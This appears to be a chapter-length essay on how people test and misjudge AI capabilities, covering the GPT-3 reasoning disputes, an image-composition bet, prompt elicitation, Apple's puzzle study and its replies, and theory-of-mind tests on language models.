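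The blogger who criticised the screening also thought that the marking penalised GPT-3 for matching the strangeness of the prompts. In one prompt, a restaurant customer without a spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the customer ask to share a neighbour's spoon, and Marcus and Davis failed it because nobody does that in a restaurant. But nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either, and a writer could reasonably continue such a story with something strange.

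Some of the marking was lenient. When GPT-3 concluded that a photograph of four composers must date from the 1920s, Marcus and Davis accepted the answer as close enough, though they noted that the photograph could have been a few years older.

Alexander also marked similar answers differently from Davis and Marcus. In his 2022 run and in theirs, GPT-3 wrote that the lawyer would go to court in the bathing suit, though this was not normally appropriate, and that the court might be understanding. Alexander gave this half credit, while Davis and Marcus gave it none, partly because in their run GPT-3 added that a court might relax its rules in hot weather.

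Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, gave the opening of the lawyer story to 15 of its paid raters. Six put the lawyer in the bathing suit, seven chose trousers, and two avoided the question. One thought the bathing suit might keep the jury's mind off the evidence. The raters presumably knew what lawyers wear, but the prompt included no instruction to be realistic, and some preferred to be funny.

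Surge AI went too far in declaring GPT-3 the winner. People who know how lawyers dress may write about a bathing suit as a joke, while a model may do so because it lacks that knowledge. If 40% of knowledgeable writers choose the bathing suit, as 6 of these 15 did, the choice is weak evidence of ignorance. Even if every ignorant writer chose it, the choice would only reduce the odds that a writer was knowledgeable to 40% of their previous value. A prompt asking what a lawyer should wear would have given much clearer evidence.

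When comparing results over time, marking consistently matters more than marking strictly. Davis and Marcus did not count flawed answers as successes, and the success rate rose from 45% in 2020 to 50% in 2022. If they had counted them, it would have risen from 55% to 60%, also 5 points. But someone who marked strictly in 2020 and leniently in 2022 would have found a rise of 15 points, and someone who did the reverse would have found a fall of 5.

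### Later models and the prompts they may have seen

In 2023, a post on the online forum LessWrong, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that OpenAI's next major model had answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's article correctly. These were all past failures, so an unchanged model would probably have passed some of them on a rerun. But even with a 50% chance on each, it would pass all 15 only about once in 33,000 attempts, so regression to the mean cannot explain the result.

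Contamination might explain GPT-4's successes on these prompts, which had been online for years and could have entered its training data. People had already raised this suspicion about GPT-3. A March 2022 blog post that retried some of Marcus and Davis's prompts was titled *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*. In their 2023 article, Marcus and Davis said that successes on published problems did not impress them because of possible contamination.

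One reader of the LessWrong post replied that the published pages mostly contained GPT-3's wrong continuations, so a model that merely copied them would repeat the mistakes. OpenAI could have written and trained on correct answers, but there was no evidence that it had. Another reader reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Two prompts are a small sample, but rewording them tests for contamination, which rerunning the original wording cannot do. Alexander had made a similar check in 2022, trying a comparable example alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts.

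### A bet on five pictures

Alexander also announced a bet in his 2022 article. Image models of the time could draw the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, for example, a model might put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor thought fixing this would require a real understanding of language. Alexander bet him $100 that a model would get such prompts right by June 2025.

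They wrote down the terms in advance, which removed some of the freedom that had caused problems in the GPT-3 dispute. The five prompts included the astronaut, a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. A model would get ten attempts at each prompt and would pass if at least one picture was right in every detail. Alexander needed three passes out of five. If they disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

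These terms were generous to the model. A model that drew each scene correctly only 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of getting at least one good picture in ten, and a 77% chance of passing at least three prompts. A win could therefore show that a model could draw such scenes occasionally, but not reliably.

The terms also left room for disagreement about what was in a picture. In September 2022, Alexander announced victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Surge AI then showed the pictures to ten raters. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, but the ten split evenly over the llama, whose bell looked to some like a globe. None thought the robot in the cathedral looked like a farmer.

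Surge AI also asked people who had not seen the prompts to guess them from the pictures. Nobody who looked at the basketball picture mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. Alexander knew what the pictures were supposed to contain, which may have helped him see it. He accepted the verdict and let the bet continue. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives most of the later scores.

| Date | System | Marker | Prompts passed |
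|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong user | 4 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander | 5 of 5 |

The score of 4 comes from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander was apparently marking the same pictures when he gave 3. He could see no lipstick on the fox. By June 2025, such differences no longer mattered, because ChatGPT 4o had drawn all five scenes correctly on its first attempt. The bet required much less, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

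In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that too, but denied that the model had mastered putting the parts of a scene together. He pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years and that developers can train a model on any known problem. He asked ChatGPT 4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

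Alexander himself had reported a failure on a harder prompt, for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. Marcus's examples are good evidence that the model had not mastered such scenes, because if it had, there would be few failures to find. But he had gone looking for failures, so his examples can't show how often the model failed on scenes people ordinarily request. Marcus's own tests included a success, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

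Image models have since improved. In April 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle along a dirt track with a police car behind it. The scene is about as crowded as the one with the fox, and the model got the riding order right, but this is a single picture that somebody shared because they liked it.

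## How testers miss abilities a system has

Anyone who looks hard enough for a system's failures will find some, as Marcus did with pictures. Some of these may be false failures, caused by the prompt, the settings or a limit on answer length rather than a lack of ability. Testers can avoid many false failures through better elicitation, which means choosing the prompt, tools and number of attempts so that a system can show the abilities it has.

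### Why a capable system fails a prompt

Testers could easily make GPT-3 fail by accident, because in 2020 OpenAI had trained it only to continue text. Gwern suggested imagining that a prompt had arrived in an unexplained email from a stranger, which might be a joke, a troll or spam. Adults seldom ask each other how many eyes a horse has, so a model might reasonably continue that question with a knock-knock joke. That response would be little evidence about whether the model could have given the number.

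A model can also misinterpret the task. GPT-3's developers showed it ten French sentences with English translations before asking it to translate another, and it did worse than when the prompt contained only the labels "French" and "English". It had apparently treated the ten examples as a story to continue. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 first scored below chance, but a better prompt raised its score to over 70%.

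Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 splits long numbers into awkward chunks, and Gwern reports that its arithmetic improved enormously when people put commas in the numbers.

A model also does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem takes many steps and the prompt calls for an immediate answer, the model has to do all the steps at once. In 2022, researchers tested Google's PaLM models on Web of Lies, a puzzle about working out who is telling the truth. With the standard prompt, models of every size scored about 50%, the same as guessing. With a prompt that had them write out their reasoning first, scores rose with model size to nearly 100%. A tester who used only the standard prompt would have concluded that larger models were no better at the puzzle.

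### How many failures it takes

Gwern (2020) told GPT-3's users that sampling, which means having the model produce text, "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked. Gwern compares the problem to giving a child an IQ test, since a child who dislikes the examiner can easily fail but hardly any child does well by accident.

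The maxim is about proof, and failures can still be evidence. Suppose that a system with an ability shows it on a share *e* of the prompts a tester might try, and that a system without it always fails. Then:

likelihood ratio for *n* failures in a row = (1 − e)ⁿ

The table uses an invented figure of 30% for *e*.

| Failures in a row | Likelihood ratio | Probability of ability afterwards, from a 50% start |
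|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 3% |

A single failure is very weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. Ten failures nearly settle the question if they are independent, but ten prompts that all call for an immediate answer could fail for the same reason. Repeated failure is strong evidence only when the tester has varied the wording, the examples, the settings and how much room the system has to reason.

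A tester can also check how close a system came to succeeding. Gwern tried to teach GPT-3 parity, which means deciding whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The model's probabilities for the two answers stayed almost exactly even, however many examples the prompt included. A model that was starting to learn the task would probably have shifted at least slightly toward the right answers, so the even probabilities were better evidence of inability than wrong answers alone. This evidence applies only to answers the model gives without first writing out steps.

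The first half of the maxim also needs care, because a tester who tries enough prompts will find one that works by luck. A model that guesses blindly gets five yes-or-no questions right once in 32 attempts on average. If a tester tries 100 prompts on it, there is about a 96% chance that at least one gets all five right. Testers can guard against this by choosing a prompt and then trying it on new questions, as they did twice in a long argument about nonsense.

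### The nonsense questions

In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He began his sessions with a prompt OpenAI suggested, which consisted of five questions and answers about life expectancy, American presidents and baseball. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. It also answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did.

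Lacker had found that GPT-3 gave serious answers to nonsense questions after that prompt. But every question in the prompt was sensible and had a factual answer, so another factual-sounding answer fitted the pattern. Lacker warned that a different prompt could change the results drastically.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI wrote a prompt describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and he included two examples of nonsense. It worked, but he had not tried many prompts and it might have been luck. Arram Sabeti therefore tested a longer version in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020).

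GPT-3 rejected 14 of Sabeti's 15 nonsense questions and 7 of his 36 sensible ones, so it was about five times as likely to reject a nonsense question. The nonsense question it answered was how to calculate the volume of a square, which people often fail to recognize as nonsense too. Five of the seven sensible questions it wrongly rejected were ones it had no way to answer, such as what Sabeti had in his pocket.

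The examples in the prompt had side effects. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because the only examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed that. Sabeti also wrote eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples, and left them out of his totals. GPT-3 rejected six of these. One asked where people learn to play the piano, and the prompt contained a nonsense question about where rocks learn to play it. GPT-3 could detect a good deal of nonsense, but it relied partly on resemblance to the examples.

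Two years later the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter repeated Lacker's charge in an Economist article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Another of its answers was that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its words.

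Hofstadter had a good point that ordinary users mostly ask easy questions and so never find such weaknesses. But his article did not give the prompt or the settings, and his examples showed little that Lacker's had not already shown. If he and Bender asked the questions in one session, each silly answer also became part of the prompt for the next question. One question, about the record for walking across the English Channel, was not quite nonsense, because an asylum seeker once walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours.

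*GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* (Willison, 2022) shares a short instruction that a LessWrong user called rictic wrote in response to Hofstadter. It told GPT-3 to answer questions about things that had really happened and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 could then often tell the two apart without seeing any examples. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski used different wording and got GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense" to the questions about the bridge and the Channel, as shown in slides on the National Academies website.

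These replies refuted the claim that GPT-3 could not recognise absurdity at all. One critic objected that the instruction made the task much easier by telling the model to expect nonsense. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assigns a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and that the instruction raises this to 1 in 3. To reach 80% confidence that a question is nonsense, the model needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 without the instruction, but only 8 with it. With the instruction, a crude clue such as the rare combination of "transported" and "Egypt" might be enough. Hofstadter's questions had therefore exposed a weakness in GPT-3, though a smaller one than he claimed.

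Ernest Davis suspected that the prompt separated ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense, so he tested this on new questions and published every result (Davis, 2022). He also let GPT-3 reply "I don't know" and added three examples. GPT-3 rejected some odd but meaningful questions, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It said it did not know whether Homer had quoted the Gettysburg Address. Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance but was certainly not reliable.

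Almost all of Davis's questions made sense, so his test mostly measured how often GPT-3 wrongly rejected sensible questions, and barely measured how much nonsense it caught. The new option of replying "I don't know" might also have led GPT-3 to give up on easy questions. Davis partly checked this by running some of the questions with rictic's original prompt. GPT-3 rejected the same questions as before and gave wrong answers where it had previously replied "I don't know", so the new option had not hidden any knowledge, at least on those questions.

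By December 2022, one user had reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without any special instruction. Hofstadter later became much less dismissive of such systems, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

Testers also reach opposite verdicts when they put different questions to different systems. The Google engineer Blaise Agüera y Arcas published impressive conversations with the company's LaMDA model, while the economist Gary Smith published foolish ones with GPT-3. In *Hey, Google engineer! I need your help*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked each of them to try the other's questions on his own system, three times each and with unchanged settings. Smith put Agüera y Arcas's questions to GPT-3 and still got poor answers, which suggests that his own choice of questions did not fully explain the earlier results. Agüera y Arcas did not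 reply, so nobody could tell whether LaMDA was the better model or Agüera y Arcas the more skilful tester.

### Apple's puzzles

Elicitation caused another dispute in June 2025, about reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave such models puzzles that the researchers could make steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. A program checked each move, and a single illegal move meant failure.

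Shojaee and colleagues found that the models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Every system fails an impossible puzzle, so those failures had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they gave no evidence about ability.

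Lawsen's other main objection was about the length of the solutions. A solution for *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write each move.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

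Most of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, too few to list a solution for 13 disks. In someone else's rerun, one model's list stopped early with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and in a few trials nearly all the programs were correct.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping the impossible crossings and all towers of more than 12 disks. They replied that the models' accuracy had begun to collapse at seven or eight disks, when the list of moves was still short. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around the 40th or 50th of 255 moves.

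Occasional slips could also ruin a long answer, since a single one counts as failure. But if slips were equally likely at every move, a model that solved 95% of the five-disk puzzles would still solve about 66% of the eight-disk ones:

0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every puzzle with five disks and almost none with eight. The length of the answer does not explain the drop, because the model must have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew. Random word choice does not explain it either, because another model, DeepSeek-R1, began to fail at about the same point when the researchers had it always pick the most probable word. Even giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help.

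Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time to remove the problem of length. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

The River Crossing results were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The hardest case was five pairs in a boat for three. Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs in a boat for two, a puzzle on which the models Apple tested had mostly failed. Shojaee and colleagues had cited that early failure in defence of their findings, but evidently not all reasoning models of the time had this limit.

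The Tower of Hanoi result held up for several models from 2025, which could not reliably write out the moves for puzzles with about eight or more disks. They could still write a program to produce the moves, although the program is so well known that they may have learned it from their training text. Lacker had noticed a similar difference in 2020, when GPT-3 wrote a correct line of code for reversing a list but made mistakes when it reversed one itself.

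Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools from their test, which they compared to an exam in which students must do calculus by hand although software could do it for them. This is reasonable for testing what a system can work out by hand, but the test is a poor guide to what a system can do for its users, because current systems can write and run a program to do the task.

### Fair comparisons with people

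Few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake, and observers would not usually conclude from a mistake that a person can't reason. Firestone argues that a fair comparison gives people and machines the same constraints. In one of his examples, an image-recognition program confidently identifies objects in images that look meaningless to people. But people can describe an image however they like, while the program must choose from a fixed list of labels. When experimenters gave people such a list and asked them which label the program had chosen, people picked the right one more often than chance.

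Millière and Rathkopf use the term anthropocentric bias for the unfair treatment of machines in comparisons with people. One form, auxiliary oversight, is overlooking that a model may have failed for a reason other than a lack of ability, such as running out of room for its answer. Another, mechanistic chauvinism, is denying that a machine has an ability because it does the task differently from a person. A calculator, for example, adds correctly even though it uses a different method from a schoolchild.

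People also judge machines against an inflated picture of human competence, a habit the philosopher Cameron Buckner named anthropofabulation. *Language Models as Models of Language* gives the example of requiring near-perfect scores before crediting a model with a grasp of grammar, while overlooking the mistakes of human speakers. Gwern points to surveys in which about 4% of people agree that lizard people rule the earth, and some report having had a fatal heart attack. Most readers attribute such answers to boredom or mischief, and would ask more questions before concluding that the respondents lack basic understanding.

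A tester who blames every failure on some outside factor will never find that a system lacks an ability. But a tester can check such an explanation by removing the supposed obstacle and running the test again. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this with two puzzles. Shorter answers did not fix the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, so lack of room was a poor explanation for them, but results on River Crossing improved greatly when the puzzles were solvable. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model as the most direct check, but warn that researchers may find a mechanism there that contributes little to what the model does.

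### Old failures and moving standards

People can underestimate a system by judging it on a real failure of a different system. In 2022, the computer scientist Samuel Bowman called this kind of mistake underclaiming. He observed that researchers who wanted to counter hype often described language software as weaker than it was. In one of his examples, a 2017 experiment had shown that reading-comprehension programs answered questions wrongly when a distracting sentence was added to a passage. Later papers cited this result as if it described current systems, which the experiment had not tested. Bowman worried that underclaiming would make critics less credible and leave people badly prepared for more capable systems.

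People may also change their standards after a system succeeds. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed in 2004 that once a machine solves a problem, people stop counting the solution as intelligence, a pattern known as the AI effect. People had long treated chess as a test of intelligence, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics attributed its victory to brute-force calculation.

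The critics may have been right about what Deep Blue's victory meant. Before chess computers, nearly everyone who played chess well could also hold a conversation and plan a journey, so good chess was a sign of broader intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superbly without those other abilities, which made chess much weaker evidence of them. Deep Blue was still just as good at chess. The AI effect becomes under-attribution when people also deny, or stop noticing, the particular ability a machine has shown.

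Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected more progress than most people, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September. Some of the other forecasts were about company revenue, which depends on demand and prices as well as ability.

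People can underestimate progress and still believe too many of a chatbot's answers, because these are separate judgements. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman judges chatbots by how well they write and expects any well-written answer to have an 80% chance of being right. Her first chatbot is right 50% of the time, so she trusts it too much. Its successor is right 95% of the time, so she trusts it too little. Because both write equally well, she sees hardly any improvement. If she predicts the next system from what she has noticed, she will expect little improvement from it too.

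## Why success on one task misleads people about the next

Even someone who has tested a chatbot fairly on one task has to guess what else it can do. Such guesses are usually right about people. A woman who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add fractions, because schools teach fractions first and calculus uses them. Skills with no obvious connection tend to go together too. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others.

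A language model's skills may not go together the way a person's do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives an extreme example, with 85 visual puzzles such as counting the regions in a picture or the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 9 puzzles, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is very good at reasoning and coding, solved 3. A human programmer could probably count the loops without difficulty. The six models also tended to solve different puzzles, so a user who has learned one model's weaknesses may know little about another's.

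*Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) describes a more direct test of whether one skill predicts another. The researchers asked models questions about physical scenes and gave them subtests of the perception and reasoning the questions seemed to need. Passing every subtest should have made a right answer to the main question much more likely. Passing made little difference, and sometimes the models did slightly worse after it. The researchers concluded that the models were often using shortcuts, meaning features of a question that give away its answer. Some subtests may also have been poor measures of the skills they were named after, which would hide any link between the skills.

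### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa and colleagues gave a name to the guess that people make after seeing a model answer a question. The human generalization function is the rule by which they adjust their belief that the model will answer some other question correctly. If *b(x)* is a person's estimate of the probability that a model will get question *x* right, and *b(x | x′)* is the estimate after seeing its answer to question *x′*, then:

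change in belief = b(x | x′) − b(x)

Participants in the survey read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from two well-known benchmarks and covered 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to puzzles meant to be hard for language models.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, just as learning that a friend knows a lot about a sitcom wouldn't improve your opinion of his arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of responses that showed no change, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the early responses and used it to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates. They ended up with 18,972 judgements.

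The researchers then tested how well a program could predict whether people would change their estimates for 492 new pairs of questions. A formula that used only whether the model's first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, a little better than guessing. BERT, which also used the text of both questions, scored 0.81. This suggests that people's generalisations depend in a predictable way on what the questions are about. The 0.81 probably overstates how predictable they are, because the researchers drew the test pairs from the two extremes of BERT's own ranking and left out the doubtful cases in between.

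People also seem to react more strongly to failure. BERT predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect people's beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be much more likely to change them. This makes sense for a human chemist, who would know her colours. But it can lead people to credit a model with too little ability, because it may fail an easy question and still be good at chemistry.

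Cases of people crediting a model with too much ability were also easy to find. Participants who saw Meta's Llama-2 correctly answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could tell which of two characters had done something clearly wrong. One had stabbed someone, and the other had taken away his son's games for skipping school. Llama-2 got that question wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one question about a football match but not in another with almost the same wording.

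### Can a better model do worse?

In principle, a more capable model can serve people less well. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Users who see the first model fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. If they see the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, they will reasonably trust it with single-variable calculus too, and it will get that wrong.

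The researchers looked for this effect in real models by scoring how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers. A belief *b* earned *b* points if the model was right and α × (1 − *b*) points if it was wrong, and they divided the total by the highest total possible. A large α represents a setting such as medicine, where trusting a wrong answer does far more harm than distrusting a right one.

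| Model | Score when both errors cost the same (α = 1) | Score when trusting a wrong answer costs 99 times as much (α = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable model, scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues concluded that more capable models can do worse when the stakes are high, because a few good answers make people overconfident in them.

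The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When α is 99, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt, on average, that the model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. A score of 0.379 means that people would give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with 61% for Alpaca. The gap is tiny and comes from BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, not from anyone's decision to use a model.

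Dividing by the highest possible total also removes the number of mistakes from the comparison. In an invented example, GPT-4 gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and Alpaca gets 60 wrong. If people rely on wrong answers as often as they expect them to be right, they will accept about 12 wrong answers from GPT-4 and about 37 from Alpaca. The survey therefore supports only the conclusion that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes than those of a much weaker model.

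Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024. They tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, with questions that ranged from easy to hard by human standards. The models generally did better on questions that people found easier, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide. But even the largest models made some mistakes on easy questions, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. Early models often avoided answering, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

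Researchers can overgeneralise too. Some social scientists now use language models in place of human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers show that a model behaves like people in one setting, such as a game about trust, and then argue that it can stand in for people more widely. In the largest check, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human result was not significant. If a single model had both rates, it would be about as likely to show an effect when the human result was not significant as when it was, so an effect found in the model would be no evidence of an effect in people.

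### The bag of popcorn

Many of the tests people give to models were originally exams for humans, and a well-known dispute began with one for young children. In one version, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, reads the label. A child who says that Sam expects chocolate has kept Sam's belief separate from her own knowledge. Psychologists treat this as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want.

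GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate" with a probability of 99%. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in such models as a by-product of learning language. The first version of the paper reported that the best model performed as well as nine-year-old children on theory of mind tasks.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's stories and tested the same model on them. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is out. The table gives the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to an answer that was right for the original story but wrong after the change.

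| Story | Ullman's change | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
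| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications right and then completely fails at 213 × 261, the sensible conclusion is that it has memorised a times table, not that it is 99% of the way to knowing multiplication. This reasoning works only if the altered question is about as easy as the original for someone who has the skill. The multiplication example may not meet that condition, since plenty of people who understand multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Most of Ullman's changes do meet it. Making a bag transparent, for example, simplifies the story.

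Some of the failures depended on small details of the prompt, however. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured the right answer when the prompt was about what Sam loves eating instead of what she believes. Ullman first reported a failure on that version too, but later traced it to an extra space in the prompt.

Kosinski responded to critics by making the test stricter. Each of 40 tasks now included eight stories, six of them controls in which the character has good reason to hold a true belief. A model that always treated the character as wrong would fail the controls. To solve a task, a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly, which random guessing between two words would achieve about once in 65,000 attempts. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to how six-year-olds performed in earlier studies.

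This scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. If mistakes were spread evenly over the prompts, then:

share of tasks solved = (share of prompts answered correctly)¹⁶

GPT-4 would then have answered about 98% of prompts correctly to solve 75% of the tasks, and GPT-3.5 about 90% to solve 20%.

### Contamination and familiar plots

Models may succeed on false-belief stories because they saw the stories and answers in training, since psychologists have published both for decades. Kosinski had an assistant write new stories in August 2021 and tested models whose training data was collected before September 2021, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised those stories.

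Testing a model on new stories doesn't rule out that it has memorised the plot, in which somebody leaves, an object moves, and the person returns to look in the old place. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suggest checking whether the model finds false beliefs where there are none, as when a story resembles the classic one but the container is transparent. A model that has learned the plot will tend to make this mistake, as GPT-3.5 did.

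Passing a contaminated test is almost no evidence of ability, but contamination doesn't show that the ability is missing. A pupil who saw the exam paper in advance may also know the subject. Altered tests can become contaminated too, and Ullman apologised in a footnote for probably giving future models the answers to his.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote two new stories for each of seven of Ullman's eight changes and tested four reasoning models on them: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. On five kinds of change, the models got nearly everything right, and Claude got full marks. On the other two, which use transparent containers or put the object on top of a container, the only credit any model got was GPT-5's half marks on two of the four stories.

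In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It missed that Adu could see the flower on entering the room. One could defend the answer, since Adu might walk towards the chest before noticing the flower. De Haan and colleagues also did not test how people would answer the stories.

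The mistake may have little to do with reasoning about beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) made small changes to the transparent-bag story to find out where models went wrong. Models often missed the step from seeing a transparent container to recognising what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating such steps in the story removes many of the errors. If so, a model can reason correctly about what Sam believes once it has worked out what she sees. A person who couldn't work out what Sam sees would probably fail the harder original story, so examiners testing people had no need to test the two skills separately.

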